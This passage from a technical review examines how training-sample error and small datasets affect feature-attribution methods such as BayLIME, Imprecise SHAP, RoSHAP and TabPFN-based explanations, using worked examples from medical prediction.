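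Suppose the model's coefficient for glucose is 0.10, but the prior is 0.30 and carries as much weight as 1,000 queries. With 1,000 effective queries, BayLIME's estimate varies half as much between runs as LIME's, but it averages 0.20, twice the model's coefficient. With 9,000 effective queries, the average falls to 0.12. A wrong prior is therefore most harmful when queries are few or the analyst sets λ very high. Slack and colleagues also found that strong priors worsened the calibration of their intervals.

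A prior that is correct about a disease can still misrepresent what a model has learned. A doctor might reasonably expect high glucose to raise the risk of diabetes. If a model trained on 60 patients has learned the opposite, a prior based on that expectation would pull the explanation's coefficient towards the expected sign and hide the model's error. Medical knowledge is more useful in training the model, where it can also correct the predictions.

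### Intervals from uncertain probabilities

*Imprecise SHAP* does try to account for scarce training data. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, replace each probability p that the model predicts with a range:

(1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, where ε = s/(n + s)

Here n is the number of training records, and s sets how cautious the analyst wants to be. The method then has three steps:

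1. For every set of known features, it measures how much closer adding one more feature brings the predicted probabilities to the model's final prediction.
2. It finds the smallest and largest values this change could take within the ranges, and combines them using the Shapley weights. This gives each feature an interval.
3. It narrows the intervals by removing values that could not add up to a possible total.

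For one protein in a dataset of 336 *E. coli* proteins, ordinary point values ranked the feature gvh first. Its interval lay entirely inside that of another feature, mcg, so the data did not clearly show which feature should rank first. For one sample in a glass dataset, calcium ranked first, but its interval was comparable with magnesium's.

The width of these intervals depends heavily on s. With s = 2, a common choice, and 300 records, a probability of 0.5 becomes a range of 0.497 to 0.503. In Riley and Collins's example with 300 heart attack patients, resampling produced risks from 0.1 to 0.8 for one patient whose original risk was 0.5. An interval that wide would require an s of about 700. For their real datasets, Utkin and colleagues set ε directly to 0.15, which corresponds to an s of 37 for 210 records.

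The formula also gives every patient the same ε. A woman who resembles 50 training patients and a woman who resembles none get equally wide probability ranges, although the model's score is much less certain for the second.

### Refitting the model on resampled patients

Retraining measures training-sample error more directly. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, combine it with SHAP:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the records and train a new model on it.
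2. Calculate SHAP values for the records left out of the sample.
3. Add up the absolute values for each feature.
4. Repeat many times, which gives a distribution of importance for each feature.

They summarise each distribution with a score:

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s

P₀ is the share of fits in which the feature had no effect, m is its median importance in the other fits, and s is the standard deviation over all fits. A feature with a median of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and an effect in every fit scores 50. A feature with a median of 12, a standard deviation of 8 and no effect in a fifth of fits scores only 14.4.

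They tested the score on 600 simulated records with 1,000 features, of which ten affected the outcome.

| Method | True features in the top 12 | Rank of the lowest true feature |
|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 fits | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 fits | 8 | 317 |
| LIME, one fit | 6 | 999 |
| SHAP, one fit | 5 | 670 |

According to the paper's text, SHAP's top 12 includes four true features, but the table shows a fifth in twelfth place. The single SHAP run gave no importance to the strongest feature. This supports refitting, but the results of one fit depend on luck, so an average over many single runs would be a fairer comparison.

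Xiang and colleagues also used a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. Three models, each trained on a different split, classified all their test patients correctly, but SHAP ranked different genes highest in each. RoSHAP combined 500 fits into one ranking, in which few genes after the eighth contributed much. Models trained on its top genes predicted well. Their accuracy doesn't establish that these are the right genes, because the three models with conflicting rankings also predicted perfectly.

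The score can also underrate an important feature that has a close substitute. Suppose two genes carry the same information, and each model uses one or the other at random. Each gene has an importance of 10 in half the fits and zero in the rest, so its standard deviation is 5 and its score is 10. A weaker gene with no substitute, whose importance has a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, would score 24. The full distributions would show the problem, since each of the two interchangeable genes would have peaks at zero and 10.

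### The bootstrap with very few records

Resampling approximates the effect of drawing new patients from the population, but it can only reuse the patients already in the dataset. If a dataset of 60 patients includes nobody with a certain combination of features, neither does any bootstrap sample. All the refitted models then extrapolate for such patients, and if they extrapolate in the same way, their explanations will agree even though no data on such patients support them.

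Each bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct records. For the leukaemia data, that is about 46 of the 72 patients, including about 16 of the 25 with the rarer subtype. The refitted models have less information than the original, so they may be less accurate and disagree more than models trained on 72 new patients. The bootstrap can therefore overestimate or underestimate this disagreement.

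Rare outcomes make this worse. If three of 60 patients have a disease, about 5% of bootstrap samples contain no cases at all. With five cases, the bootstrap standard error of their average is typically about 16% too small, even for normally distributed values, and a single estimate could easily be a third above or below that typical value. Drawing more bootstrap samples does not help, because they all reuse the same five cases.

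Xiang and colleagues suggest that ten fits are often enough because a feature's total importance is approximately normal, so its mean and standard deviation describe it. Their proof assumes that different patients' attributions vary independently, which is doubtful because a gene's attributions change for many patients at once when a refitted model stops using it. Xiang and colleagues report that the normal approximation fails on the leukaemia data, where a few patients can dominate the variance. Even when it holds, a standard deviation estimated from ten fits has an error of about 24%.

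### Bayesian ranking for small samples

Vatian, Gusarova and Tomilov (2025), in *Feature Ranking on Small Samples*, avoid refitting. Their method trains a model once and then makes its predictions random, usually by adding a little noise to its parameters. For decision trees, it follows both branches wherever the tree splits on the feature being tested. It compares the predictions with and without each feature using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

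p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the predicted probability with the feature and q the probability without it. If removing glucose lowers a patient's risk from 0.8 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.09. The average over all patients determines the feature's rank.

In the general version, the analyst chooses the size of the noise, typically about 0.01. That size is the same whether the model was trained on 50 patients or 50,000, so the noise cannot measure error from the training sample. For logistic regression, the method instead estimates a distribution for the weights from the data, and this distribution widens when records are scarce.

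Vatian and colleagues tested the logistic version on two synthetic datasets and two large COVID-19 datasets. They measured the correlation between rankings from independent samples of patients, which is a good measure of training-sample error. The abstract describes the rankings as highly consistent with only 50 records, but on one synthetic dataset the consistency at that size was extremely low. On one COVID-19 dataset, consistency was higher with 50 records than with larger samples. They suggest that such a small sample may contain too little information, so this agreement is not good evidence that the ranking is right.

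On average, the new method was the most consistent, followed by SHAP on Bayesian logistic regression, SHAP on ordinary logistic regression, and the ordinary regression's own coefficients. The first two were close, so much of the improvement probably comes from the Bayesian model rather than the new way of ranking features.

### Withholding poor explanations

A hospital could also show an explanation only when it is likely to be good. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, REX, to make this decision, using explanations that people had labelled as good or poor. Its inputs are the attributions and measures of their faithfulness and stability. If REX's score is below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction.

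They tested it on a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a football shot. Volunteers who knew football rated SHAP explanations for 1,050 shots, with five ratings for each. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing good explanations from poor ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reason for withholding | AUC |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| A model of human preferences | 0.53 |
| Unusual explanation | 0.49 |
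| Uncertain prediction | 0.46 |
| Input far from the training data | 0.39 |

For a model of football shots, distance from the training data was a poor guide to which explanations people disliked. The model was trained on 21,337 shots, so it probably faced few that were far from its training data. Distance may be more useful in a small hospital, where training data is scarcer.

Even with more than 5,000 individual ratings, REX was only moderately accurate. Stradiotti and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on high-quality human annotations, which would be expensive for a hospital to collect. If doctors labelled 50 explanations for testing, half of them poor, an AUC of 0.64 would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the hospital could not be confident that REX was better than guessing.

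The labels also measure whether people agree with an explanation. If a model wrongly treats high glucose as protective and SHAP reports this correctly, doctors would probably label the explanation as poor. Withholding the prediction would protect the patient, but the hospital should also tell the model's developers about the fault the explanation revealed.

### Estimating fewer quantities

If the data are insufficient to separate the effects of two features, a hospital can report their joint effect. In the earlier example, there were 40 records and a correlation of 0.95 between glucose and insulin. For a patient one standard deviation above average in both, each attribution has a standard error of about 0.24, but their sum has a standard error of only 0.08. The hospital can report the sum without changing the model.

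Analysts should choose such groups from medical knowledge before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise the choice of groups could also change with a new sample, as with the tumour scores in the melanoma study.

Removing features also leaves less to estimate and reduces Monte Carlo error. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of queries that guarantees a chosen accuracy for LIME, which grows roughly in proportion to d⁵ × 16^d for d features. Going from ten features to five divides this number by about 34 million, although LIME needs far fewer queries in practice. However, a remaining feature may take over the effect of a removed one.

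A logistic regression is simple enough to read directly, which avoids the errors of LIME's surrogate and SHAP's sampling but not training-sample error. In Vatian and colleagues' experiments, the ranking based on ordinary logistic regression coefficients was the least consistent of the four. This may be partly because a rare symptom can get a very large coefficient by chance, whereas SHAP gives it little average importance because few patients have it.

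Penalties make the coefficients steadier but bias them. In the example with 40 records, a ridge penalty of 10 on the sum of squared weights reduces the standard error of the difference between the glucose and insulin weights from 0.48 to 0.08. It also shrinks the estimated difference to a sixth of its true size on average, so a true difference of 0.30 would appear as 0.05. The combined effect shrinks by only 11%. A penalised model is therefore reasonable for estimating the combined effect of the two features, but not the difference between them.

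### Pretrained models

Because TabPFN is already trained, its attributions do not vary with random starting weights, but they still depend on which patients' data the hospital gives it. Its pretraining works somewhat like a penalty, because it favours some patterns over others when several fit the data equally well.

The evidence that TabPFN predicts well is fairly good. In a comparison in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.851 for a random forest. The same study introduced ShapPFN, a pretrained model that produces Shapley values along with its predictions. ShapPFN's AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a similar model without built-in explanations, so adding them did not reduce accuracy.

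Better predictions do not guarantee steadier attributions, as the leukaemia models showed. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) used SHAP to explain TabPFN's predictions on synthetic data with two informative features. Those two received most of the importance and the random features almost none. This is encouraging for hospitals with many irrelevant measurements, but distinguishing informative features from random ones is easier than dividing importance between two correlated features such as glucose and insulin.

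To test directly whether TabPFN or a penalised logistic regression gives steadier attributions, researchers could draw separate samples of 50 or 100 patients from one large dataset and give each sample to both models. The better model for this purpose would be the one whose attributions changed less between samples while staying close to those from the full dataset.
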